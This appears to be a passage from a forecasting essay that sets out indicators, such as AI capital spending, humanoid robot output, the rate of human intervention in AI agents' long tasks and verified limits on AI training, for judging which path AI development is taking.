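Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure for AI investment. The threshold of $2 trillion is about 6.5 percent of American output, enough for a first doubling in five or six years if it all went into automated industry. There is no good figure for human checking in factories. The nearest substitute is in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which reports how often people had to step in when OpenAI's agents completed tasks lasting four to eight hours.

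| Sign | Latest value | Threshold | Step it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made in a year | About 16,000 in 2025, few of them for real work | 500,000, mostly for real work | Growth |
| Machinery's share of American output | 1.1% in 2017 | 2.2% | Growth |
| AI capital spending | $725 billion planned for 2026 by four companies | $2 trillion a year, with much of it going to robots and factories | Growth |
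| Work done without human checking | People stepped in on over half of OpenAI's successful longer tasks | People supply under 5% of labour, in factories as well as offices | Alignment |
| Verified limits on AI training | None | A binding limit that American and Chinese inspectors check in each other's data centres | Regulation |

AI spending is the easiest of these signs to misread. Companies racing to superintelligence would spend just as much, so the total does little to distinguish the two futures. The four companies plan to spend 77 percent more than they did in 2025, and at that growth rate their spending would reach $2 trillion in under two years, but a forecaster would learn more from what they buy. The detailed tables behind the machinery figure appear years late, so new orders for machine tools would be a better sign to follow.

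People may also stop checking AI because they are in a hurry, even if it hasn't proved reliable. A fall in checking should therefore raise the estimated probability that alignment is solved only if serious incidents become rarer at the same time.

The sign for regulation has to appear by a certain date. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and he estimates that a crash programme to build data centres open to inspection would take 6 to 18 months. To finish by the end of 2028, governments would have to start between mid-2027 and mid-2028, or else switch off existing chips while they built the new centres.
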